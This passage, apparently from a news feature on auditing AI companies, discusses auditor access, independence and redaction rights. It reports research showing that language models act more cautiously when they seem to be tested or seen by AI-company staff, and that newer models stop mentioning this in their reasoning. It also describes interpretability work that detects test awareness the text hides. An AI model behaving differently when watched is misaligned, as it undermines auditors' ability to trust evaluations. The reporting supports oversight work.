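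Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. But working beside employees every day could make auditors reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

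Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from published findings, but it could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, since some findings could help attackers. Letting someone outside the company decide disputed cases would be a more workable safeguard, much as Casper and colleagues suggest for disputes over access.

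Auditors also cannot assume that a language model will behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks but varied what they could tell about the user. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, so an auditor who reads only the text is less likely to notice.

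Access to the weights may help, because it allows measurements that an outsider with only the model's answers could not make. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of its internal activity to look for signs that the model was representing a conversation as a test. They found such signs in cases where the model's text did not mention a test. They could not check any single case against a known answer, but the signs appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

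Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when nothing suggests that anyone is checking it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not help people anticipate problems. The Michigan study, for example, could measure the sepsis model's failures only after hospitals had started using it.

There may also be too few auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone for every role on the team that developed the model, because nobody can properly audit work they don't know how to do.
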